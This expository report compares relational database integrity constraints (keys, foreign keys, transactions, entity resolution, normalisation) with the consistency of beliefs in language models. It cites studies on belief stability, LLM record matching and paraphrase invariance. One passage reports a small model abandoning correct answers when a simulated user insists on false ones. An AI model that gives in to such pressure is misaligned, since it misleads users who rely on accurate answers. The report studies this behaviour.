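# Database integrity constraints as a model for consistent beliefs in language models

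## What database constraints do, and what counts as a belief in a language model

A relational database is a collection of tables with rules, called integrity constraints, about what the tables may contain. The database software rejects any change that would break one of these rules. A large language model is a program that produces text, and people now ask it for many of the facts they once looked up in databases, such as who works where, which country a city is in, or how old somebody is. It has no tables and no declared rules. It may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, or make two statements that cannot both be true.

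Databases seem to have solved the problem of consistency decades ago, which makes them an appealing model for machine beliefs. The quality of that model depends on what constraints do and on whether a language model has anything like beliefs for them to act on.

### A small database

Three tables are enough to show the parts. The people and firms in them are invented.

**Cities**

| city_id | name | country |
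|---|---|---|
| C1 | Lisbon | Portugal |
| C2 | Oslo | Norway |

**Employers**

| employer_id | name | city_id |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Harbour Press | C1 |
| E2 | Fjord Energy | C2 |

**People**

| person_id | name | birth_year | city_id | employer_id | spouse_id |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ana Duarte | 1984 | C1 | E1 | P2 |
| P2 | Tomas Berg | 1981 | C1 | E1 | P1 |
| P3 | Ana Duarte | 1990 | C2 | E2 | (empty) |

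Each row can be read as a sentence. The first row of the people table records that person P1 is named Ana Duarte, was born in 1984, lives in Lisbon, works for Harbour Press and is married to person P2. Codd (1970) proposed organising data this way in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks*, which uses the terms "primary key" and "foreign key" in the sense they still have. The schema is the declared structure of the database (its tables, columns, types of value and constraints).

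A key is a column, or a set of columns, whose value identifies exactly one row. Here person_id is the key of the people table. The name column cannot be the key, because two women are called Ana Duarte. The database rejects a second row numbered P1 and any row without a number. Codd (1990), in *The Relational Model for Database Management*, illustrates the problem of missing key values with an employee table that has two rows for somebody named Knight. Both rows lack an employee number and list the same salary and town, and one also lacks a birth date, so nobody can tell from the table whether the company employs one Knight or two.

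A key also requires rows with the same person_id to have the same birth_year, so nobody has two birth years. Such rules are called functional dependencies, and they need not involve a key number. The course slides *Database Consistency* (Chomicki, 2008) use a table in which a person's name determines their city and salary. Two rows that give Gates of Redmond salaries of 20 million and 30 million make the table inconsistent.

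The city_id column of the people table is a foreign key, which means each value in it must match a city_id in the cities table. The database rejects a row that puts Ana in city C9 because the cities table has no C9. A database has referential integrity when every foreign key value in it has a match. A foreign key can also refer to its own table, as spouse_id does. The *Data Integrity* chapter of Oracle's current database manual explains that a foreign key can be empty, so P3 can have no spouse on record.

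Designers can add their own rules. Suppose this database has three: a birth year must be between 1900 and 2026, nobody can be their own spouse, and if P1's spouse is P2, then P2's spouse must be P1. Chomicki expresses the general idea in logic. Let D be the database and Σ the set of constraints, written as logical formulas. The database is consistent when D ⊨ Σ, meaning that every formula in Σ is true in D.

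Now Ana and Tomas divorce. Two rows have to change, and after the first change the database still lists Tomas as married to Ana but no longer lists Ana as married to Tomas. Databases usually handle this with a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect as a whole or not at all. In Codd's 1990 book, the system checks each constraint either by the end of the single request or at the end of the transaction, just before the changes become permanent. Date (2001), in *Constraints and Predicates*, objects to waiting until the end of the transaction. Date's example is a rule that a certain supplier and a certain part are in the same city. Both move from London to Paris, and if the transaction runs a query between the two updates, the result shows them in different cities. Date would rather make both changes in one statement, so that no query can run between them. Under either approach, a change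 must pass the check before it becomes permanent. Date calls this requirement the Golden Rule: no update may give the database a value that makes the conjunction of its constraints false.

Codd made the database system responsible for checking constraints. His 1970 paper already had users declare tables in a system catalogue, the database's description of itself. His 1990 book puts the integrity constraints there too and has the system trigger the checks without a call from any application program. Codd's reasons are that integrity concerns the whole community of users and not one programmer, and that compliance should not depend on anyone's voluntary act, such as remembering to include the checking code. Chomicki adds a practical reason, that different programs can make different assumptions about the same data. Codd also demanded a rigorous proof that no other language the system supports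 could bypass the rules in the catalogue.

### Consistency is not truth

Suppose Ana was born in 1985 but the table has 1984. That value passes every check because it is a whole number in the permitted range and the only birth year in the only row for P1. The year 1921 would pass too. A designer could catch 1921 by adding a rule about employees' ages, but no sensible general rule would catch 1984. Even an empty database satisfies all the constraints above, since it has no rows that could violate them (a separate convention determines whether a missing row counts as a denial).

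Constraints divide the possible states of a database into permitted and forbidden ones, but many permitted states are false. *More on Consistency* (Date, 2019) defines a consistent database as one that conforms to all *stated* constraints, and compares a database that violates any of them to a logical system containing a contradiction. In a textbook chapter on constraints and predicates, Date explains that the system cannot test each row against its meaning, because what it means for a supplier to be "under contract" or "located" somewhere is a matter of interpretation left to the people who use the data.

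An inconsistent state cannot correspond to a true state of affairs, as Date observes in *Relational Theory for Computer Professionals*. If Ana is married to Tomas and Tomas is not married to Ana, at least one entry is wrong. This assumes that the rule is right. The database above would reject a historical figure's correct birth year of 1897 because its designer didn't consider historical figures.

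A violation also doesn't show *which* entry is at fault. Suppose a clerk changes Tomas's employer to E3, and the employers table has no E3. The clerk may have mistyped E2, or E3 may be a real firm whose row the clerk was about to add. Codd's 1970 paper makes this point with an example about suppliers, projects and departments. It treats consistency as a property of the database's state at an instant, however that state arose, and notes that the system normally needs information from a person to tell a faulty entry from an unfinished one.

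### Where a language model keeps a fact

A language model consists of a fixed procedure and a set of numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has about 70 billion of them. To answer a question, the program cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through 80 layers in turn, where the weights determine how the numbers combine. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training produced the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to make the tokens that actually followed in the training text more probable.

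A language model has no row for Oslo. A training step on a sentence about Oslo changes many of the model's weights, and those weights also help produce sentences about Bergen or fishing. Researchers can find traces of particular facts inside a network, but a trace has no key, and no declared rule governs it. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) similarly conclude from earlier work on consistency and model editing that factual commitments do not behave like isolated entries in a knowledge base, since revising one can affect related ones.

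The computation a language model runs also depends on how the question is worded, whereas a database query for P1's birth year reads the same cell however the programmer phrases it. If the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, even the same wording can lead to different answers. Chomicki notes that organisations often leave constraints unenforced when data come from several independent sources. Training text is an extreme case, with millions of authors and no common schema.

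### A working test of belief

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) proposes a practical test in which a system believes, or appears to believe, a proposition if its answers are consistent with that proposition and with its other beliefs. Such a system gives the same answer to differently worded versions of a question and gets the implications right. For example, a model that believes Oslo is in Norway should also agree that Oslo is a Norwegian city and that P3, who lives in Oslo, lives in Norway.

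The question-answering model in the paper failed the second half of the test. It denied that a swallow is a fish and yet answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills. (Kassner and colleagues went on to store such answers in a memory outside the model and revise them there.)

Kassner and colleagues require *correct* answers about implications, so their test depends on truth as well as consistency. A model that wrongly believed swallows were fish should, given that belief, say that they have gills, which is false but consistent. In this report, a belief is a proposition that the system treats as true across relevant questions and tasks, whether or not it is true.

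Language models have improved a great deal since 2021, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether the word "belief" now describes them well. The paper treats this as a question of prediction. If a model has a degree of belief that a patient has chronic kidney disease, a single number should be enough to predict its answers when someone asks for a probability, a screening recommendation, or advice on a bet.

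They tested nine models in three settings, with 500 cases in each. In the first, the model made the kidney disease decision using patient data from a US national health survey. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, and judged whether a given player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average outcome. Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decision prompts came in matched sets of three that should lead to the same choice. For example, "Screen if the probability is at least 20%" matches "a missed case costs four times as much as a needless screening", and both match a bet that wins four points or loses one. In general, odds of r to 1 correspond to a threshold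 of 1/(r + 1).

For each case Smolin and Wilder inferred a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief. They assumed that the chance of a yes on decision prompt j follows

logit Pr(yes on j | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α_j and β_j are constants fitted to the prompt. A higher degree of belief can therefore only make a yes more likely. The restriction does real work. With no limit on the formula, one real number could encode any behaviour whatever, and a good fit would mean nothing. Probability reports were assumed to scatter around z itself, which fixes the scale.

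Smolin and Wilder tested this on new cases by inferring z from one group of answers, such as the three likelihood reports, and using it to predict the others. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the weaker ones scored much lower. Giving each case a second hidden number hardly improved the predictions. In the best models, the directly stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

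Framing still affected the weaker models, which often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than the one at which they made the equivalent decision under another description. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model shown. Smolin and Wilder offer a charitable reading of the weaker models, in which their answers vary systematically with something like a degree of belief, but the models do not translate it into actions on a common scale.

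In another experiment, they sampled several passages of reasoning about the same case for two models, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers came from which passage preceded the question, so the same weights can support different beliefs in different conversations. A database has one current state that everybody consults, so before comparing a language model to a database, one has to decide whether the model's beliefs belong to the weights or to the weights plus a particular stretch of text.

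This is good evidence that a capable model tends to have one underlying answer to a question, however it is worded. But the design tests only one proposition at a time. It doesn't test whether a model's belief about one thing fits its belief about another, which is the kind of consistency most database constraints enforce. The propositions are also uncertain judgements about material in the prompt, rather than settled facts such as which country Oslo is in. Smolin and Wilder limit the result to single decisions about yes-or-no unknowns, and grant that a sceptic could accept all of it and still deny that the models believe anything.

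### How beliefs lean on one another

Dies and colleagues look at the relations between propositions. In their example, a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The belief that Oslo is in Norway is more fragile because it has a plausible rival, though the two beliefs look equally strong when considered separately.

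Graded stability measures this. For a believed proposition P, it is the fraction of other propositions x, among those the model believes or leaves open, for which the probability of P given x stays above the threshold for belief. If there were 1,000 such propositions and the probability of the Oslo belief stayed above the threshold for 880 of them, its stability would be 0.88. The probabilities come from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity to sort statements into true, false and neither. For conditional probabilities, the probe classifies a sentence of the form "Given x, P."

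Across 12 open models, average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical facts. Belief strength alone accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs of equal strength and had a simulated user push back. The less stable belief moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The effects were small, though, and the 95% interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

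Their check on coherence may matter more here. To be coherent, the measured probabilities for P, for x and for P given x must satisfy four inequalities. At most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all four exactly, but the typical pair needed an adjustment of only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points per probability to become coherent. A database system would have rejected almost all of the pairs, because it treats nearly consistent data as inconsistent. Some of the discrepancy may come from the probes, which only estimate a model's support for a statement.

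Dies and colleagues point out that a mistaken judgement that no counterevidence could change would be highly stable, and they advise against treating the stability measure as a score to maximise.

### The argument from databases to beliefs

Some researchers take the analogy literally, as in a 2023 proposal to repair language models that violate declared constraints. The full argument for using database constraints this way has six premises and concludes that a system's beliefs can be kept consistent in the way a database is. Those beliefs could still be false, since the conclusion is only about consistency. Whether the premises hold may also depend on whether they are applied to a model's weights or to a belief store, which is a record of propositions outside the weights that the system writes to and reads from.

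1. *Beliefs are separate items.* A clerk can read or delete the row for P3 and leave every other row as it was. If changing one belief in a model unavoidably disturbs its neighbours, there is no single item for a rule to accept or reject.

2. *Each belief has an identity.* The number P1 shows that two updates concern the same Ana Duarte. Sentences carry no such number. Two of them can express one belief, and a single sentence about "Ana Duarte" can express two.

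3. *People can state the rules.* That marriage runs both ways is easy to write down. Much of what people recognise as a contradiction is not, because it depends on background knowledge and admits exceptions. Even a written list can conflict with itself: Oracle warns that its database does not verify that the conditions placed on a column are compatible.

4. *A procedure can find the violations.* With three rows it can simply look. A model's beliefs are not laid out for inspection, so somebody has to ask for them, and the questions one could ask have no end.

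5. *Every change passes one gate.* Further training can change what a model treats as true, and so can a document pasted into a conversation. An instruction in the prompt to stay consistent resembles the checking code that Codd wanted out of application programs, since it works only when somebody remembers to include it.

6. *There is a sound response to a violation.* A database can refuse the change, because the state before it was consistent. A freshly trained model offers no such state to fall back on. Refusal can also protect a mistake. If the table wrongly has Ana married to Tomas, and a clerk enters her real husband without touching Tomas's row, the rule that marriage runs both ways will reject the correction and keep the error.

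## Keys and entity resolution: deciding which records describe the same thing

Suppose a table of cities uses the city's name as its key and has a column for the mayor. One row lists a mayor for New York City, and another lists a different mayor for The Big Apple. The table follows its rules, since no two rows have the same name and each row has exactly one mayor. The key doesn't prevent this conflict because it only stops two rows from sharing an identifier, and here one city has two identifiers. Replacing the names with numbers would not help, because a clerk who thinks these are two cities will give them different numbers.

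Somebody therefore has to decide which rows describe the same thing before a uniqueness rule can work. Database researchers call this task entity resolution, and it can go wrong in two ways. A false split gives one thing two identifiers, as with New York, and hides a contradiction because the conflicting facts are stored under different identifiers. A false merge gives two things one identifier. If a clerk merges the two women called Ana Duarte, the merged row would need two birth years, so the database will reject it. But if the Oslo row contained only a name and a phone number, the merge would go through, and the Ana in Lisbon would acquire a stranger's phone number.

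### From pairs of records to a score

Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, trace the first automatic method for entity resolution back to a project that Newcombe and colleagues described in 1959. Newcombe's team wanted to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records, but the two files shared no number that identified a couple.

Comparing every birth with every marriage would have taken 3.9 billion comparisons, on a computer that linked ten records a minute. So the program compared two records only when their surnames had the same Soundex code, a letter and three digits that similar-sounding names often share. This step, called blocking, saves a lot of work, but it misses any true pair whose surnames have different codes.

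Newcombe's program then compared the records field by field. In one example, the husband is Ayad on the marriage record and Ayot on the birth record (both names have the code A300), the wife's initials are M T on one and B T on the other, and the birth provinces of both spouses agree. Because no single field is reliable, the program combined them into a score. It found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of the links it made were wrong.

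Fellegi and Sunter put the scoring on a formal footing in 1969. Let γ be the pattern of agreements and disagreements between two records, m(γ) the probability of that pattern if the records match, and u(γ) its probability if they don't. The match weight is

W(γ) = log m(γ) − log u(γ).

If the fields are independent, each one adds its own term. A field that agrees adds log(m/u), where m and u are now the rates of agreement on that field among matches and non-matches. A field that disagrees adds log((1 − m)/(1 − u)), a formula that *Assessing the accuracy of record linkages with Markov chain based Monte Carlo* (2019) gives with logarithms to base 2. Take an invented pair of records with the same surname and birth year but different cities:

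| Field | Result | Rate among matches | Rate among non-matches | Ratio | Weight (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | +6.57 |
| Birth year | agrees | 0.9 | 0.02 | 45 | +5.49 |
| City | disagrees | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.22 | −2.17 |
| All three | | | | 950 | +9.89 |

This pattern is 950 times as likely if the records match, but the probability of a match also depends on how rare matches are. Suppose two files each list the same 10,000 people once. They form 100 million pairs, of which only 10,000 are matches, so the odds before any comparison are about 1 to 10,000. Multiplying by 950 gives odds of 0.095, and the probability of a match is 0.095/1.095, or about 9%. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since about 1,710 matching pairs and about 18,000 non-matching pairs show this pattern. If the cities had also agreed, the ratio would have been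 34,200 and the probability about 77%.

Blocking on birth year would raise the starting odds 45-fold, but birth year could then no longer count as evidence, so the answer would still be 9%. The program would also miss the 10% of true pairs whose birth years differ.

Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds for the weight. The program links pairs above the upper one, keeps pairs below the lower one separate, and passes the rest to a person. They proved that, for given rates of the two kinds of error, no other rule leaves fewer pairs for the person. The proof requires the true values of m and u, but estimates of them usually assume that fields are independent. That assumption fails for brothers, who share a surname and often a city. According to Binette and Steorts, the theoretical error rates don't hold in practice, and for the 1990 US census the people in charge chose thresholds by looking through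 lists of candidate pairs.

No method can settle whether some pairs of records describe the same person. A list of people killed in El Salvador's civil war includes Julian Andres Ramos Rojas and "Jiliam Rmaos", both recorded as dying on the same day in the same municipality. Binette and Steorts note that the two records could describe one victim or a father and son.

### How one false merge spreads

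The last step, clustering, groups records using the judgements about pairs. Identity is transitive, so if records A and B describe the same thing, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how programs use this to infer the third match without comparing A and C. But a program only guesses whether two records match, so it may match A with B and B with C but judge that A and C are different.

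*Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) uses three restaurant records to show how transitivity can produce false matches. Two are for a Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle, with different phone numbers and addresses. The third has only the name. The program scores the third record 0.91 against Portland and 0.88 against Seattle, because it has no phone number or address to conflict with either. Transitivity then makes all three one restaurant, though the Portland and Seattle records were never compared. The number of false pairs grows with the size of the groups, so a single false link between a cluster of 40 records and a cluster of 60 creates 2,400 of them.

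Pavani and colleagues measured the effect of transitivity on six datasets using F1, which combines the share of declared matches that are right with the share of true matches found (1 is perfect). Their starting method linked each record only to its best match, so links could not chain. On a set of bibliographic records, adding transitivity raised F1 from 0.32 to 0.89, because many true matches were reachable only through intermediate records. On a set of five million records, it lowered F1 from 0.67 to 0.002. They conclude that transitivity is safe when over 90% of declared matches are right and severely harmful when fewer than about half are.

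They fix this by directly comparing up to three records from each cluster before merging, and cancelling the merge if any comparison fails. This restored the 0.67. They also let users declare rules that no score can override, such as that a different phone number means a different restaurant. On the restaurant data, such rules raised cluster purity, the share of records that belong with the majority of their cluster, from 53% to 84%. Here declared rules help decide which records describe the same thing, though they also depend on that decision.

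Checking implied matches is also an easy way to find errors. If a matcher accepts A–B and B–C but rejects A–C, at least one of the three decisions is wrong. *TransClean* (2025) uses such rejections to choose which links people should check. A group that passes this test can still contain wrong matches. *The sameAs Problem* (Raad, Pernelle and colleagues, 2019) surveys the web of public datasets in which publishers declare that two names denote one thing. Combining over half a billion of these declarations with the matches they imply put more than 177,000 names for various countries, cities and people into a single group. One project removed logical inconsistencies from such groups, but 60% of the pairs that reviewers judged to be different things were still together in a group that was now consistent.

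### Language models as matchers

Language models match records much more accurately than older rules. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) collected 755,540 labelled pairs of records from sources such as sanctions lists and company registers. A rule-based program that had been in production use scored an F1 of 91.3%, GPT-4o scored 99.0%, and an open model small enough to run locally scored 98.2%. All three scores are somewhat inflated, because answering "same" every time would score 87%, and a third of the pairs are secondary records that the system had merged automatically. The gap between the rules and the models is still large. The rules gave a match score of 0.98 to the records of two men called Khalid Mehmood on a Pakistani list, even though their identity numbers and fathers' names differ.

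Agreement between two models is weaker evidence of a match than it seems. *Beyond coauthorship*, a 2026 analysis of transport research, asked Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet whether pairs of author names belonged to the same person. The models gave the same verdict on only 157 of 372 pairs. Both were confident of a match for seven pairs, and six of those matches were correct. The seventh pair was Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, who are different people but share coauthors.

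The more serious problem is that models make more false matches as a company's records accumulate. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on French suppliers, using official company numbers to determine the right answers. They showed a model some verified records of a company plus one new record, and asked whether the new one belonged. They kept the new record the same while increasing the number of verified records from one to sixteen. When the new record came from a different company with a similar name, the false match rate rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points for six open models, and from 0.5% to 24.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.

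Giving the models more records of an entity improved their matching a little, but mostly it made them more likely to declare a match. A larger file contains more details that a record of a different entity could share. The length of the input was not the cause, since repeating one record sixteen times lowered the false match rate in five of the six open models. A wrong record in the file also made further errors more likely. When Han and colleagues replaced one of four genuine records with a record from another company, Qwen2.5-32B's acceptance of that company's other records rose from 31% to 55%.

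The drift towards yes did not appear for Czech and Bulgarian companies, where a single record with a full address already identified the firm. Where the drift does appear, a stricter threshold helps. Han and colleagues used labelled data to set one threshold for a test on deliberately confusable records. With it, five of the six models found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true matches as they did by comparing against a company's first record alone, with no detectable loss of precision.

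### Resolving what a model says as it says it

These experiments start from records that people compiled. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) takes its facts from a language model instead. Its knowledge base, GPTKB 2.0, starts with the American engineer Vannevar Bush. GPT-5.1 lists facts about him as triples of subject, relation and object. Whenever an object names an entity, the program checks whether that entity is new and, if so, prompts GPT-5.1 for facts about it.

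Suppose the triple is [Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich], and the base already has an entity called Munich with the description "The capital of the German state of Bavaria". The program fetches the five entities with the most similar labels. It gives a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, the new label, the source triple, and each candidate's label and description. The model can pick a candidate, reject all of them, or answer that it is unsure. Here none fits, because an actor's notable work is not a city. GPT-5.1 then writes a one-sentence description of the new Munich, a 2005 film, and a second check compares it with the descriptions of entities that have exactly the same label. If that check also finds no match, the film gets its own identifier. Later requests for facts include the description, so the model lists facts about the film rather than the city.

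The same procedure handles different names for one entity. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a paper about the public website, gives the example of the triple [Emerald City, contrastsWith, The Big Apple]. The model identifies The Big Apple as New York City, and the program records the nickname as an alias.

The check on descriptions matters most when many entities share a label. GPTKB 2.0 has 309 separate entities called Faculty of Law, far more than fit in a list of five candidates. In a smaller knowledge base built without this check, 5 of 100 new entities were merged into existing ones, and in 22 of 100 correct merges the chosen entity already had a duplicate.

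The full run took 70 days and cost $6,992. It produced 38.4 million triples and reduced 2.3 million labels to 1.6 million entities. Some 132,000 of those entities share a label with at least one other. The researchers checked four samples of 100 decisions by hand:

| Decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| Merged, same label | 98 of 100 |
| Merged, different label (alias) | 91 of 100 |
| Kept apart, same label | 100 of 100 |
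| Kept apart, different label | 95 of 100 |

The search for duplicates in the last row covered only the 20 most similar labels, so the true figure may be lower. Because the samples are small, the alias figure could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%. By the time the program had explored half a million entities, its first check had merged 5.7 million mentions into existing entities. If even 2% of those merges were wrong, over 100,000 facts pointed to the wrong entity.

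One triple lists Eleonora Gonzaga as an influence on her son Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a duke of Urbino. The program mistakenly attached the triple to a Holy Roman Empress of the same name who lived a century later. A rule that nobody can be influenced by a person not yet born would have caught this. It's harder to think of a rule for another mistake in the samples, where the program merged GSettings, an interface that Linux programs use to read their settings, with dconf, the system that usually stores them.

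The project's first version, described in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), resolved identity after collecting the facts. It used names as identifiers, then grouped people by birth date and merged two if their names were similar and 30% of their triples were identical. This method can find two names for one thing but can't easily separate two things that share a name, because their facts are already mixed together. Hu and colleagues also counted the members of the eurozone with and without resolution. Names alone gave 365 members and GPTKB 2.0 gave 30, while the real number was 21. The surplus comes partly from listing governments as well as countries.

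### Same in what respect?

Homonyms can be told apart only when context comes with the name. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) includes five pairs of different people from the Mongol world whose names are identical. All five models tested got every pair wrong from the names alone. Given further evidence, one model, Sol, separated four pairs and declined to answer on the fifth, which is the right response when the evidence is insufficient.

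A person and a fictional character based on that person are harder to tell apart, because context can mislead too. The historical Macbeth and Shakespeare's Macbeth share a name, a crown, a country and a rival called Duncan, so a score that counts agreements will be high. But the real Duncan died in battle, whereas in the play Macbeth murders Duncan in bed. In logic, if *a* and *b* are identical, everything true of one is true of the other, so merging the two Macbeths would add the murder to the historical king's record. It is better to give each Macbeth his own key and link them with a "based on" column that doesn't copy facts between the records.

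Raad and colleagues describe several such weaker links. One makes identity relative to a chosen set of properties. Two medicines with the same chemical structure can count as the same for a doctor but as different for a buyer who cares about the manufacturer. Another version also lists which other properties may carry over from one medicine to the other, such as its purpose but not its price.

Suppose Harbour Press, employer E1 in the small database, splits into a book publisher and a magazine publisher. Each has some claim to be the old firm, but they can't both be it, because transitivity would then make them identical to each other. One may keep the key E1 if the law treats it as the continuing firm. Otherwise the database needs two new keys, an end date for E1, and a record that both firms succeeded it. A similarity score can't settle the choice, because it depends on what the table is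 supposed to count.

The easier cases depend on the same choice. Sakura Sushi is two restaurants but may be one brand. Han and colleagues had to tell their models that branches of a company count as the same and that separate legal entities within a group don't. Without such a rule, people disagree. In a study that Raad and colleagues cite, three experts each judged 250 statements from the web that two things are identical, and accepted 73, 132 and 181 of them.

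### Merging in a store and in the weights

Entity resolution can therefore give a belief store most of what a key requires. The store keeps a list of aliases for each identifier. Once "The Big Apple" and "New York City" map to the same identifier, both mayors are recorded under it, and the rule against two mayors can detect the conflict. Resolution doesn't determine which mayor is right, and it doesn't make the stored facts true. Human checkers rated 94.5% of 200 sampled triples in GPTKB 2.0 as true, and correct identifiers would not repair the rest.

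Such a store should probably treat the two kinds of error differently. A later merge can repair a false split, but a false merge mixes facts about different things and, if Han and colleagues' result carries over, leads to more false merges. This is a reason to require strong evidence before merging, allow an "unsure" option, and record the name and source that each fact arrived with, so that somebody can undo a bad merge. GPTKB 2.0 keeps much of this record for its identity decisions, though it has no outside evidence for the facts themselves. It also describes each entity in one fixed sentence instead of showing the model a growing file, which may avoid the drift that Han and colleagues found.

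A model's weights have no list of aliases to edit. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested how changing only the subject's name in a question affects a model's answer. They asked 13 models about 14,672 facts, using the title of the subject's Wikipedia article and other names that redirect to it. Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but called Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms, an actor. Conversely, it got a footballer's sport wrong under the name José García Castro but right under the nickname Pepillo II.

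Small spelling changes did little harm, while aliases and abbreviations did much more. The strongest models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones surely recognise more aliases, so the rates may be out of date.

Nishida and colleagues found that a model's accuracy when an entity was given one name often depended on how often the entity occurred in the training text under all its names, as well as on how often that name occurred. If the model stored facts separately under each name, only the frequency of that name should matter. Facts learned under one name therefore seem to help with another, but not reliably. Two names in a database either lead to the same row or don't, whereas in a model's weights they are connected to a degree that can differ from one pair of names to the next.

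Training a model on the sentence "Jack Back is David Guetta" may teach it to repeat that sentence when asked, which adds one belief. In a database, changing one identifier links every fact about Jack Back to Guetta at once, including facts that nobody thought to check. Training doesn't guarantee this, so developers can only find out whether the model applies Guetta's occupation, birthplace and record label to Jack Back by asking about each one under both names.

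## Paraphrase invariance: giving one answer to differently worded questions

Calling David Guetta by another name is one way to reword a question. People also change the verb, the order of the clauses or the tone, and a system with settled beliefs should give the same answer each time. Let f(x) be a system's answer to question x, and let g be any rewording that keeps the meaning. The system is paraphrase invariant if

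f(g(x)) = f(x)

for every such g. The equals sign ignores differences that don't matter, so "1/4" equals "0.25".

A well-designed database has this property with almost no extra work. To find the country Ana lives in, a programmer can start from her row and follow city_id to the cities table, or list the residents of each country and look for P1. Both queries read the same cell and return Portugal, because the tables are normalised, meaning that each fact is stored in only one place. If the people table repeated the country in every row, Ana's row might have Portugal and Tomas's row Spain, and two queries about Lisbon could disagree.

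A language model computes each answer separately, and nothing forces it to give the same answer to "Which country is Lisbon in?" and "Lisbon is a city in what country?" In an early study, *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues found that the models of the time often answered reworded factual queries inconsistently.

### Wording, chance and pressure

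Invariance differs from accuracy, since a model that answers "Spain" to every wording of the Lisbon question is invariant but wrong. It also differs from stability under repeated sampling, where the wording stays the same and only chance varies. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 prompts that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each for two countries. Two answers to the same prompt had different first items 32% of the time. An experiment on rewording therefore has to establish how much answers disagree when the wording doesn't change.

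Social pressure from a user can change a model's answer even when the question stays the same. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, separated this effect from that of wording by keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings. A simulated user then insisted on a false answer for up to four turns. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, answered 313 of 1,500 questions correctly in both wordings and gave in on 300 of those. It then answered 267 of the 300 correctly in a new conversation, but only 24 when asked again in the old one.

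Those two prompts also differed in wording, so Dutta and colleagues ran a control on 46 cases with the same final question. The model got 16 right with the full history and 42 right when the history contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. Its weights could still produce the fact, but the full conversation interfered. They found no clear effect in this control for the Qwen and DeepSeek models tested.

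### Steady scores, unsteady answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how the wording of questions affected 13 models. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword each question under an instruction such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a casual tone", and discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two questions asked for the same information. Finally, an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another, had to give a score above 0.75 in both directions. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the procedure on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

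The models ranged from Qwen-3 0.6B to GPT-4.1. The four benchmarks were SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). The program always picked the most probable token to avoid random variation in the answers. Accuracy averaged over all wordings was usually within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points.

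Answers to individual questions were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the original wording earned a different grade from the majority of wordings. In up to 47% of paraphrase sets, at least two wordings earned different grades. (The second figure may be too low, since the paper's appendix implies about 65% for the same model and benchmark.) An invented example with four wordings per question shows how a steady average can hide this:

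| Question | Original | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Correct on any | Correct on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | yes | yes |
| B | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | yes | no |
| C | wrong | right | right | right | yes | no |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | no | no |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Every wording scores 50%, and so does a majority vote, but the original wording gives a misleading grade on questions B and C. The 75% matters more if a person can check the answers and retry, while the 25% matters more if the answers go straight into another program.

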